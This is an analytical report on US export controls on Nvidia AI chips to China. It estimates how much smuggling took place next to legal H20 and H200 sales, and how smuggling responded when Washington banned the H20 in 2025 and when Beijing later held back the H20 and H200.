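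The three estimates are not independent, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's resale estimate both build on CNAS's work. Only the diversion estimate uses a different method, and it too draws on press reports. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when US prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

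Customs records provide a better check because they do not depend on reporters or guesses about vendors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3 billion consistent with smuggling. Smuggled computing power cost about $50,000 per H100e in 2024 and $23,000 in mid-2025, so the gap would represent roughly 60,000 to 130,000 H100e on this route alone. This suggests that CNAS's lowest figures are too low, but it cannot confirm the totals.

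The estimate for smuggling before the H20 ban is well below 660,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 is 159,000 H100e, about a third of it in the last quarter. If smuggling continued at that quarter's pace in early 2025, the total had reached roughly 210,000 H100e by the end of March.

### How much China bought legally

The legal figures are much firmer because Nvidia is a public company and reports its sales. ChinaTalk gives these totals:

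| Chip | On sale to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 2023, to October | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Nvidia's American competitor AMD also sold Chinese buyers about 32,500 of its equivalent of the H20. Allen puts Nvidia's disclosed sales of all products to China, not just AI chips, at more than $9 billion for the year to the end of October 2023. Epoch AI puts sales of the H20 alone at almost $18 billion.

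By these estimates, legal Nvidia chips supplied about 378,000 H100e between October 2022 and April 2025, compared with roughly 210,000 from smuggled chips. For 2024 alone, the comparison depends on the work the chips were for. CNAS cites a Reuters report that Nvidia shipped 1 million H20s that year, which is 150,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 159,000 for smuggled chips. But H100e doesn't account for memory, and a million H20s can read their memory at a combined 4 million TB/s, around seven times as fast as the smuggled chips together.

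CNAS tried to correct for this by estimating how much of each chip's peak computing power a developer can use. It assumed that training uses 40 per cent of an H100's peak and 60 per cent of an H20's, while inference uses 12 per cent of an H100's and 80 per cent of an H20's. On those assumptions, an H20 can do as much inference as an H100 but less than a quarter as much training. The legal trade therefore supplied most of China's new Nvidia capacity for inference, while smuggled chips made up a large part of the new capacity for training.

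### What the two trades side by side can prove

In 2024, Chinese companies bought a million legal H20s and probably more than 100,000 smuggled chips. The H20 therefore did not fully displace smuggled chips, but it may have kept smuggling well below what it would otherwise have been.

Measuring that effect requires knowing how many chips smugglers would have sold in 2024 if the H20 had never existed. If a tenth of the H20s' computing power would otherwise have come from smugglers, smuggling would have been 15,000 H100e higher, or about 174,000. If all of it would have, the total would have been about 309,000. Both numbers are within Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the actual total, which runs from 64,000 to 419,000, so the uncertainty about how much was smuggled is larger than the effect being measured.

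Comparing 2023 with 2024 is more informative, because the legal chip got much worse in between. There was little smuggling in 2023, when buyers could legally get an H800, and a lot from 2024, when they could legally get only an H20. ChinaTalk argues that large numbers of smuggled chips probably began to accumulate only in 2024 because China had legal access to powerful Nvidia chips until the end of 2023. If that is right, legal sales of the H800 had been limiting smuggling.

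Other things changed at the same time, though. CNAS attributes the increase partly to the October 2023 rule and partly to the ever larger computing facilities that AI companies were planning. Nvidia was also making many more H100s, which gave smugglers more to divert, and the brokers had had time to find suppliers and customers.

China legally bought about 154,000 H100e in the year the A800 and H800 were on sale and about 150,000 in 2024. Including smuggled chips, total purchases roughly doubled between the two periods. Some of the smuggling therefore met new demand that the earlier volume of H800s could not have covered, though H800 sales might have grown had the chip stayed legal.

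Epoch AI's quarterly smuggling figures for 2024 can't show whether smuggling slowed when the H20 went on sale early that year. Epoch AI calculated them by dividing its annual total in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier, so they rise through the year because production rose.

### Who bought the legal chips

China's largest internet companies bought near-threshold chips in bulk. CNAS's 2023 paper mentions $5 billion of orders by Chinese technology giants for American AI chips that needed no licence. According to press reports from that year, cited in CNAS's 2025 paper, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the e-commerce company Alibaba placed orders of around 100,000 chips. H20 orders jumped in early 2025 as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models, according to the Reuters report that CNAS also cites for the 2024 shipments. This fits the H20's strength in inference.

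These companies had good reason to stay with legal chips. An order for 100,000 chips attracts attention, and CNAS assumed that even smugglers posing as cloud companies would keep their orders below that size to avoid press coverage. The large platforms also had a legal way to train on stronger chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 1 million H100e in data centres abroad, and lists clusters for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in Southeast Asia among its projects.

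The platforms may have bought some smuggled chips without reporters finding out. Reporters find dealers through their advertisements, but a company that arranges its own smuggling doesn't need to advertise. Epoch AI's resale estimate assumes that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips arrive in ways that reporters would struggle to detect.

DeepSeek may have bought both legal and smuggled chips. It says it trained its V3 model on H800s, and IFP's *The H20 Problem* states that the vast majority of the chips behind V3 and its successor R1 were H800s and H20s. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, claimed that the company and its parent had at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s. If so, the H100s would make up over a third of their computing power, measured in H100 equivalents.

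Allen, who reports the claim, says DeepSeek would have an incentive to hide any H100s because disclosing them would mean admitting a breach of US law. He also reports strong evidence on the other side, since many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links, such as the H800. This makes it plausible that V3 was trained only on H800s, but it does not show that DeepSeek owned no other chips.

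### Who bought the smuggled chips

The smuggled chips went to a more varied group of buyers. Epoch AI's list ranges from an electrical appliance maker that ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million to a merchant in Shenzhen with 60 A100s and a college student with six.

Data-centre operators who rent out computing power were probably among the biggest customers. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that Chinese operators had plenty of them. Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, found dealers selling to data-centre suppliers the following year. Rental makes the final users hard to identify, because a start-up, or a large platform that buys only H20s for itself, may train on rented H100s that were smuggled.

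The clearest evidence on named buyers comes from C4ADS, an American research group that traces trade in sensitive technology. For the New York Times investigation in 2024, it searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted Nvidia chips and the servers that would contain them. It found 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought such chips after October 2022. The US government had put some of them on its Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation, so they needed a licence to receive American goods. Others were large universities or research laboratories.

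Procurement documents only cover buyers who publish them, and in China those are mostly public bodies. The search proves that such bodies bought restricted chips but does not show what share of the market they made up. Their orders seem to have been small. A later search by C4ADS (2026), covering July 2025 to January 2026, found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven servers, for $1.7 million.

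### Why the H20 did not satisfy these buyers

One reason is that many of the buyers wanted to train models. In 2024, a smuggled H100 at $50,000 cost about a third as much per unit of computing power as an H20 at the early 2024 server price. For inference, the H20 was better value, at about $6,000 per TB/s of memory bandwidth against $15,000 for the smuggled H100. CNAS found that smuggled chips generally did not cost much more than the same chips bought legally in the United States, with a typical markup of about 30 per cent in the cases it collected.

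The size of the orders also mattered. The vendor who spoke to the New York Times sold 200 or 300 chips at a time. A company that bought 300 H100s needed about 38 servers, while matching their computing power with H20s would have taken 2,000 chips in 250 servers. Few start-ups or university departments have room for that. Small buyers may also have waited longer for legal chips, since they were competing with customers who ordered 100,000 at once, whereas smugglers delivered within weeks in 2024. This last point is a guess, because no investigation has documented how long small buyers waited for H20s.

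The H20 was not a legal alternative for bodies on the Entity List. Under the chip limits, exporters could sell it to most of China without a licence, but they needed one to sell to a listed body, whatever the chip's performance. A listed body would have had to get an H20 through an intermediary in breach of US law, just like an H100, so it had little reason to choose the weaker chip. Legal sales to other companies could affect these buyers only indirectly, by leaving more smuggled chips for them or lowering the price.

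Barred buyers probably account for a small part of the total, though secret military purchases would not appear in public documents. The purchases C4ADS traced come to dozens or hundreds of chips, while single commercial deals ran to thousands. Most chips smuggled before April 2025 therefore probably went to companies that could lawfully have bought H20s, and a better legal chip might have changed those companies' choices.

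## What happened when the H20 was banned in April 2025 and allowed again in July?

In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, by then the main AI chip that Chinese companies could legally buy from Nvidia. In July it said sales could resume. This episode is the closest thing to a test of whether legal chips reduce smuggling, because a large legal supply was cut off within days and reporters were talking to grey-market dealers at the time.

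Dealers said that demand for smuggled B200s rose sharply after the ban and eased once the H20 looked likely to return, which is the pattern displacement would produce. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion of banned chips had reached China in the meantime. But smugglers would have sold some of these chips without the ban, and the share of H20 demand that shifted to smuggled chips depends heavily on the unit of measurement.

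### Three months without legal sales

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before that date and could not ship another $2.5 billion before its quarter ended on 27 April. It took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It told investors to expect the ban to reduce H20 revenue by about $8.0 billion in the following quarter, which ended on 27 July.

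Nvidia's forecast of the loss fits its recent sales, although the company was lobbying against the ban and had a reason to make the loss look large. Without the ban, H20 revenue in the previous quarter would have been about $7.1 billion, and Chinese orders were growing.

Legal H20 sales to China stopped after the April ban. In its August results, Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China during the July quarter, although it sold about $650 million of the chips elsewhere.

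The July reopening was slower. Nvidia announced on 15 July that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. Officials began reviewing the applications in late July. By 27 August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). No new H20s had arrived in July, so any change in the grey market that month was a response to the prospect of them.

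### What the Financial Times found

In the Financial Times on 24 July 2025, Wu and Olcott reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's AI chips were smuggled to China in the three months after the H20 ban. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, they drew on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. The total includes H100s and H200s, but buyers wanted the B200 most and could find it most easily. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) adds that several distributors began selling B200s in May to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI companies.

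The largest seller that the reporters identified was Gate of the Era, a five-month-old company in Anhui province. It had obtained at least two bulk shipments of B200 servers, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The Financial Times estimated that it sold several hundred servers for almost $400 million, two-fifths of the total.

Other dealers advertised on the Chinese social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu and let customers test a server before collecting it. Nvidia said it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

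The traders told the reporters that leading Chinese technology companies avoided smuggled servers because using them would risk breaking foreign rules. The traders' customers were mostly independent data-centre operators, smaller companies and organisations on US blacklists.

Many news outlets reported the $1 billion figure, but they were repeating a single Financial Times investigation. For example, DigiTimes' *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* cites Reuters, CNBC, The Register and Tom's Hardware, which were all summarising the Financial Times. So most of the evidence on the three months of the ban comes from one team of reporters.

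### What smuggled B200 servers cost in 2025

The Financial Times reported prices for May and July. The Wall Street Journal reported a price in early March, before the ban. *WSJ* (2025), a summary by the trade-law publication WorldECR, repeats that price.

| Date | Price in China of a server with eight B200s | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Early March 2025, before the ban | about 4.3 million yuan or more | over $600,000 |
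| Mid-May, five weeks into the ban | more than 4 million yuan | about $560,000 |
| Late July, after Nvidia announced the H20's return | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | $420,000 to $490,000 |

The Wall Street Journal's price is for a server with eight Blackwell chips, probably B200s. The July price was about 50 per cent above the US price. If the US price was the same in May, the markup that month was 70 to 100 per cent.

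Prices for smuggled chips were lower five weeks into the ban than in March, and they kept falling. If the ban had sent many new customers to smugglers and supply had stayed the same, prices should have risen. Smugglers must have been increasing the supply of B200s faster than demand grew. Some former H20 buyers may still have turned to smuggled chips, and their demand could have kept prices from falling further. But the price record shows no sign of this, and no reporter published a price for the weeks immediately before and after the ban.

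### How much of the lost demand moved to smugglers

Displacement is the share of legal demand that moves to smuggled chips when a legal outlet closes. The simplest estimate treats the whole $1 billion as new business created by the ban and compares it with the H20 sales Nvidia lost. The results below are calculated from Nvidia's and Epoch AI's figures, but neither published such a comparison.

In dollars, smugglers sold $1 billion of chips while Nvidia lost $8 billion of sales, so displacement was 12.5 per cent.

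Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, 55 per cent of them B200s, with the combined computing power of about 44,000 H100s (44,000 H100e). China's earlier H20 imports had cost about $82,000 per H100e, so the lost $8 billion would have bought about 98,000 H100e. Measured in computing power, displacement was therefore about 45 per cent.

| Unit | H20s that Nvidia could not sell | Smuggled chips | Smuggled as a share of lost |
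|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $8 billion | $1 billion | 12.5% |
| Computing power | 98,000 H100e | 44,000 H100e | 45% |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.6 million TB/s | about 0.15 million TB/s | 6% |

The first two results differ because computing power cost more when bought as H20s than when bought from smugglers, who charged only about $23,000 per H100e. A dollar spent on smuggled chips bought 3.6 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on H20s, which matches the ratio of 45 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Replacing all the computing power of the lost H20s with smuggled chips would have cost only about $2.2 billion.

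The third row shows memory bandwidth, which matters most for inference. At about $12,000 each, there would have been about 650,000 lost H20s, with a combined bandwidth of 2.6 million TB/s. The 24,000 smuggled chips had about 6 per cent of that, assuming the ones that weren't B200s were H200s. To replace all of the bandwidth, buyers would have needed about 340,000 B200s, at a cost of nearly $18 billion at the July price.

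Smuggled chips could have replaced almost half of what the ban took away from buyers who trained models, but they replaced very little for buyers who ran finished models. The lower figure is the better guide to how much of the H20's own work moved to smuggled chips, because H20s were mainly good for inference.

The dollar comparison has two smaller problems. First, smugglers' prices covered complete servers, while Nvidia's revenue covered only the chips. At 1 million yuan for an eight-chip server, buyers would have paid about $11.3 billion for servers containing the 650,000 H20s, which lowers displacement to 9 per cent. Second, the ban began almost three weeks before Nvidia's July quarter. Adding the $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship in April to the lost $8 billion gives displacement of 9.5 per cent in dollars and 34 per cent in computing power.

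### What smugglers would have sold without the ban

All of these shares are based on the assumption that smugglers would have sold nothing if the H20 had stayed legal. That is certainly wrong, because smugglers sold large numbers of chips throughout 2024, when anyone in China who was not on a US blacklist could buy an H20.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in the last quarter of 2024 is about 52,000 H100e, more than the 44,000 H100e that the Financial Times documented during the ban. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Epoch AI tried to estimate all smuggling and the reporters counted only what they had evidence for. Still, the $1 billion alone does not show that smuggling increased.

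Displacement depends on how much more computing power smugglers sold during the ban than they would have sold without it. Suppose they would have sold 52,000 H100e without the ban. If they sold 60,000 during it, displacement was 8 per cent of the lost H20 computing power, and if they sold 100,000, it was 49 per cent. Nobody knows the real total well enough to choose between these figures.

The usual volume was probably also rising, because the B200 was new. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in December 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip 'Blackwell' Distributed from China... Resold in Third Countries*. A Shenzhen dealer told the Wall Street Journal that a Shanghai customer had ordered more than a dozen Blackwell servers in January 2025 and put about $3 million in escrow. In early March most Chinese orders were still for the H200, at about $250,000 for an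 eight-chip server, but buyers who wanted the best chip would have moved to the B200 as it became easier to get.

A change in which chip models were smuggled could alone have nearly doubled the smuggled computing power. Epoch AI's estimate implies that smugglers brought in about 56,000 chips in the last quarter of 2024. The same number of chips in mid-2025, in the mix that Epoch AI assumed for the Financial Times's $1 billion, would have totaled about 103,000 H100e. A large increase in H100e during the ban would therefore not prove that any H20 buyer had turned to smugglers.

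The timing also suggests that much of the trade was under way before the ban. Some sellers in March promised delivery within six weeks. On that schedule, a customer who received a server in mid-May would have ordered it in early April. Gate of the Era's owners set up the company in February, two months before the ban.

### The Supermicro case

The largest known smuggling scheme was operating in the weeks after the H20 ban. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two others with diverting the company's servers to China. A company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers went to China between late April and mid-May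 2025.

Those weeks came directly after the H20 ban, but the ban did not start the rush, which messages quoted in the indictment date to January. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw urged his contact at the buying company to hurry: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Within days he offered to ship 512 B200s by February.

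He was trying to beat new export restrictions due to start in mid-May. These appear to be the AI diffusion rule, a set of worldwide limits on chip exports that the Biden administration had issued in January, although Gerut attributes them to the Trump administration. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May (Asia Times, 2026). The people running the largest known scheme were therefore working to a deadline that was unrelated to the H20 and fell five weeks after the H20 ban. A rush of servers before that date could also explain why B200 prices fell between May and July.

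The scheme also began well before the ban, around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty and the third defendant is a fugitive, so the allegations against those two remain unproven.

How far this changes the estimate of displacement depends on whether the Financial Times counted the same servers. Its reporters mentioned Supermicro repeatedly as a popular brand on the grey market, but they also saw Dell and Asus machines, and Epoch AI could not tell how much the two totals overlap. Two extreme cases give a range:

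- **Complete overlap.** At a 50 per cent markup, $510 million of servers would have sold for about $765 million in China. If that trade would have gone ahead regardless of the H20, only about $235 million of the $1 billion could be a response to the ban, or 3 per cent of Nvidia's lost sales.
- **No overlap.** Smugglers sold about $1.8 billion of chips in three months. If all of it was a response to the ban, displacement was 22 per cent in dollars.

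The truth is probably between the two but closer to the lower end, because the scheme had already been running for a year and a half. The ban may still have made the scheme's Chinese customers more eager to buy, or willing to pay more, even if it didn't change when the servers left the factory.

### Why the effect of the ban may have been larger

Other evidence suggests that the simple estimate is too low. The Financial Times called its $1 billion figure a minimum, and its reporters could only count deals that left documents or that someone would discuss. If they found half of the trade, every share in the table would double, before subtracting what smugglers would have sold anyway.

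Buyers also had plenty of H20s when the ban began. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch and the ban, and Nvidia sold about a quarter of that, or about 375,000 chips, in the last ten weeks. Installing that many takes time, so a company that had just received its order could wait a few months before looking for alternatives, especially if it expected Washington to lift the ban. A longer ban would have used up these stocks and given smugglers time to find more suppliers, so displacement could have been considerably higher over a year than over three months.

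The large internet companies that bought most H20s were the buyers least likely to buy smuggled chips from a dealer in Shenzhen. If they accounted for four-fifths of the lost orders and bought nothing from smugglers, the other buyers would have lost $1.6 billion of H20s, and $1 billion of smuggled chips would be more than 60 per cent of that. The average rate of displacement could therefore be low even if the rate among smaller companies was high. The four-fifths is only an illustration, since Nvidia does not publish its H20 sales by customer.

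The large companies may also have used smuggled chips. The servers in the Supermicro case reportedly went to Alibaba, which has denied receiving them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The large companies could also rent smuggled B200s from the independent data-centre operators who were the dealers' main customers. In either case, some of the H20 demand that seemed to disappear would have moved to smuggled chips without the dealers seeing the final user.

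### Why Epoch AI's figures do not confirm the increase

Epoch AI's model has more smuggling during the ban than the rest of its data would produce because Epoch AI added an increase in response to the Financial Times investigation. The model is therefore not independent evidence of displacement.

For most of 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI used CNAS's range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per vendor in its model. For April to July 2025, it raised the top of the range to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era, so that one vendor in a hundred would sell at an annual rate of 40,000 chips or more.

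The new ceiling is close to Gate of the Era's annualized sales. The company's $400 million of sales would be about 9,600 chips at the average price in Epoch AI's conversion, or about 38,000 a year at the same pace. If Epoch AI raised only the ceiling and left the typical vendor's sales unchanged, the average vendor in its model would sell about 50 per cent more during the ban than before it.

Epoch AI then spread its annual estimate over the quarters using the same division of 2025 into the months before, during and after the ban. Any mid-year peak therefore reflects its reading of the Financial Times, and citing both sources means citing the same evidence twice. The assumption is reasonable, since a model that did not account for a seller known to exist would be worse.

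Epoch AI's diversion estimate depends less on the Financial Times, but it rests largely on the Supermicro case. It therefore does not show how much of the effect came from the H20 ban and how much from the organisers' rush to ship before mid-May.

### What happened to demand in July

Traders told the Financial Times that the B200 market became quieter after Nvidia announced the H20's return. Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* that some buyers still wanted the B200 for its performance. Notebookcheck reported that sales dipped while customers considered the legal alternative, but DigiTimes wrote that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong.

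This is the most direct evidence of displacement, because the traders themselves linked the change to the H20. They also had little reason to invent it, since a dealer with B200s to sell does not benefit from telling a newspaper that customers are losing interest.

It also fits the prices at the time, which gave buyers a good reason to wait for H20s if they ran finished models but no reason if they trained models.

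The evidence is thin, however. The article appeared only nine days after Nvidia's announcement, and none of the accounts gives sales figures for the weeks before and after. Customers who were waiting for the H20's price had postponed a purchase and might have returned to the dealers a month later. Some may have been waiting for the B300, the B200's successor, which distributors were already advertising for delivery later in the year, rather than spend 3 million yuan on a B200 server in July.

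The fall in price is even weaker evidence. The price of a B200 server fell by 12 to 25 per cent from mid-May to late July, but the H20's return could have affected only the last nine days. The Financial Times did not publish weekly prices that would show whether the price fell faster after 15 July.

Beijing began to discourage Chinese companies from buying the H20 before large numbers could arrive. If they had arrived in August, sales of smuggled B200s over the autumn would have shown whether the lull lasted.

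## What happened when Beijing held back the H20 and H200?

Few H20s reached China after the US let sales resume in July 2025, because Beijing urged Chinese companies not to buy them. In December 2025 President Trump approved the far stronger H200, but Chinese customs stopped it at the border within weeks. Because Beijing held back these chips without a new US ban, both cases are a test of whether companies turn to smugglers when they cannot get a legal chip.

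In January 2026, two resellers said companies were asking about grey-market H200s, but the price of an H200 server had barely changed since the previous quarter. When the first licensed H200s reached the mainland in August 2026, grey-market prices kept rising, but the deliveries were tiny and H200s were becoming more expensive to rent worldwide.

### The H20 in autumn 2025

Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that Beijing urged companies to avoid the H20 and pushed them towards chips from Huawei, Alibaba and MetaX. Nvidia's sales suffered, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in the quarter. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China, so some customers may have preferred Chinese chips even without pressure from Beijing.

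Grey-market prices give little sign that the lost H20 orders moved to smugglers. A server with eight H200s cost about 2.1 to 2.2 million yuan in the last quarter of 2025, according to *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026) by Shanghai Metals Market, a Chinese firm that tracks dealers' prices. That was about a fifth more than the $250,000 such servers cost in March 2025.

Given the H20's strengths, we would expect a small rise in demand for smuggled chips. At the late 2025 price, a smuggled H200 server cost about 56,000 yuan per TB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with about 31,000 for an H20 server the previous summer. A company that wanted H20s for inference had little reason to pay so much more if a Chinese chip could do the job. Epoch AI's view that the evidence on this period is unclear still seems right.

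### Washington opens the H200 and Beijing stops it

The H200 was a much better offer than the H20, with more than six times the computing power. Caixin Global's *Beijing's H200 chip dilemma* (2025) described the US aim as keeping China one generation behind. Importing the H200 would help Chinese AI companies but take customers from the Chinese chip and software makers that Beijing wants to build up.

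To get a licence under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an exporter had to show that its sales would not reduce supply to US customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the chips. Because the chips entered the United States for testing, the government could collect a 25 per cent import tariff on them.

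The rule capped shipments of each chip to China at half the number sold to US customers for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 per cent of them to US customers, which would let China buy 850,000. Including a comparable AMD chip raised the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. CNAS did not regard the cap as firm, since the administration could change the rule or approve exports above it.

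Beijing had already begun to resist H200 purchases. Fortune's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (2026) cited a report that officials had asked some companies to stop ordering. According to CNAS, customs officials then told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, while companies were told to buy them only when "necessary". Officials also discussed exemptions for universities and for research and development. Beijing published no ban, so it could loosen or tighten the restrictions as it liked.

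### Why the same chip makes a cleaner comparison

After the H20 ban, the estimated share of lost demand that moved to smugglers ranged from 6 to 45 per cent, depending on whether the comparison used memory bandwidth or computing power. When the legal and smuggled chips are both H200s, the choice of measure doesn't matter, because each smuggled chip replaces exactly one legal chip, whether the buyer trains models or runs them.

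A company that pays a smuggler more for an identical chip must want it sooner, or want to avoid the checks that come with a licence. If it had already ordered legal H200s, the smuggled chips are clearly replacing legal ones.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Chinese companies had never been able to buy H200s legally, so the hold delayed a new legal source rather than cutting off an existing one. The grey market was also supplying H200s before any were sold legally, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, which reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers.

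The hold also made smuggling harder, because customs officers looking for H200s can catch smuggled chips as easily as licensed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market* (2026) described patchy supply and greater risk for buyers. Extra demand might therefore have raised prices without raising the number of chips sold.

### What resellers said in January 2026

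Two resellers told the South China Morning Post that the customs hold had pushed some buyers with urgent needs to consider the grey market (*China tech's GPU dilemma*, 2026). One had received "a couple of inquiries" for the H200 in two days. He put the price of an eight-chip server at about 2.3 million yuan ($330,000), roughly 50 per cent above the official list price in mainland China.

This evidence is thin because it concerns inquiries rather than purchases, and the hold was only days old. Tom's Hardware repeated the story without citing any other dealers.

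The markup was probably smaller than 50 per cent. A premium of that size implies an official price of about $220,000. *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was charging Chinese buyers about $27,000 per H200. Eight would cost about $216,000, so the official price seems to cover little more than the chips, while the reseller was quoting for a whole server. If the rest of the server cost 500,000 yuan, the real markup was about 13 per cent.

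The premium also predated the hold, and the January quote was only 5 to 10 per cent above the previous quarter's price. Some buyers were evidently willing to pay extra to get an H200 immediately, but the hold had added little to the price by January.

### How many H200s China ordered and received

Reports of H200 sales in 2026 range from zero to 2 million because they count different things at different times. A Chinese company needed a US licence and then Beijing's permission to import the chips, and many licensed chips never got that permission.

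- **December 2025:** Reuters reports Chinese orders for more than 2 million H200s, against an Nvidia stock of 700,000.
- **Late January 2026:** Beijing conditionally clears ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 between them, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*.
- **24 February:** A US Commerce Department official tells Congress that Nvidia has sold none, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.
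- **14 May:** The United States has licensed about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but no chips have arrived, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.
- **Mid-July:** Washington has licensed more buyers, but deliveries remain negligible, writes Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.
- **August:** ByteDance and Tencent have each received about 10,000, according to Financial Times reporting in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.
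- **November:** Several large internet companies have about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more are waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report.

The licences for ten companies allow at most 750,000 chips in total. Another figure for US approvals, nearly 580,000, is consistent with that limit if some companies were approved for less than the maximum. The Financial Times reported a maximum of 100,000 per company, but The Next Web found no other source for this. All of these figures are for chips that companies were permitted to buy, so they do not conflict with the negligible deliveries in July.

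Beijing intended to let in far fewer. In July its officials told companies that they could receive limited numbers for training, and approvals might total fewer than 200,000. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, had to approve each purchase. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts provide a rough check on the deliveries. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. That would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says the total may include other chips, and some may have stopped in Hong Kong. If "several" companies means four or five, 40,000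 to 50,000 H200s had reached the mainland by November, about 2 per cent of the original orders.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, so Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of them. Reuters' sources said small quantities had entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If these chips went to buyers with US licences, they may have evaded Beijing's controls without breaching US export law, in which case they would not count as smuggled.

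On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Three days later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not expect the policy of allowing H200 sales to change, according to IBTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. A summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week produced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Licensed sales were therefore still allowed but had stalled as December 2026 began.

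### What happened to grey-market H200 prices

No published figures show the price of a grey-market H200 falling after the deliveries. The table gives dealers' prices in mainland China for a server with eight H200s. Shanghai Metals Market recorded the August and September prices itself and took the prices for late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 from public media.

| Date | Price of the server | Legal supply at the time |
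|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 1.8 million yuan | None |
| October to December 2025 | 2.1–2.2 million yuan | None; Trump approves sales in December |
| 21 January 2026 | 2.3 million yuan | Customs hold in force |
| April to June 2026 | 4.8–5 million yuan | US licences; no deliveries by mid-May |
| 24 August 2026 | 5.35 million yuan | First deliveries |
| 16 September 2026 | 5.7–5.78 million yuan | Small deliveries |
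| End of October 2026 | more than 6 million yuan | Several companies have about 10,000 chips each |

These are mostly asking prices, and Shanghai Metals Market warned about false quotes in September, but a recorded purchase suggests they were realistic. A Chinese university bought two H200 cards in October at 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). At that price, the eight cards in a server would cost 3.5 million yuan. Shanghai Metals Market's *5090 Complete Machine 620,000, H200 HGX Up 6%* reported that dealers in September were asking 4.1 to 4.2 million for a server built from plug-in H200 cards, which leaves a plausible 600,000 to 700,000 for the rest of the machine.

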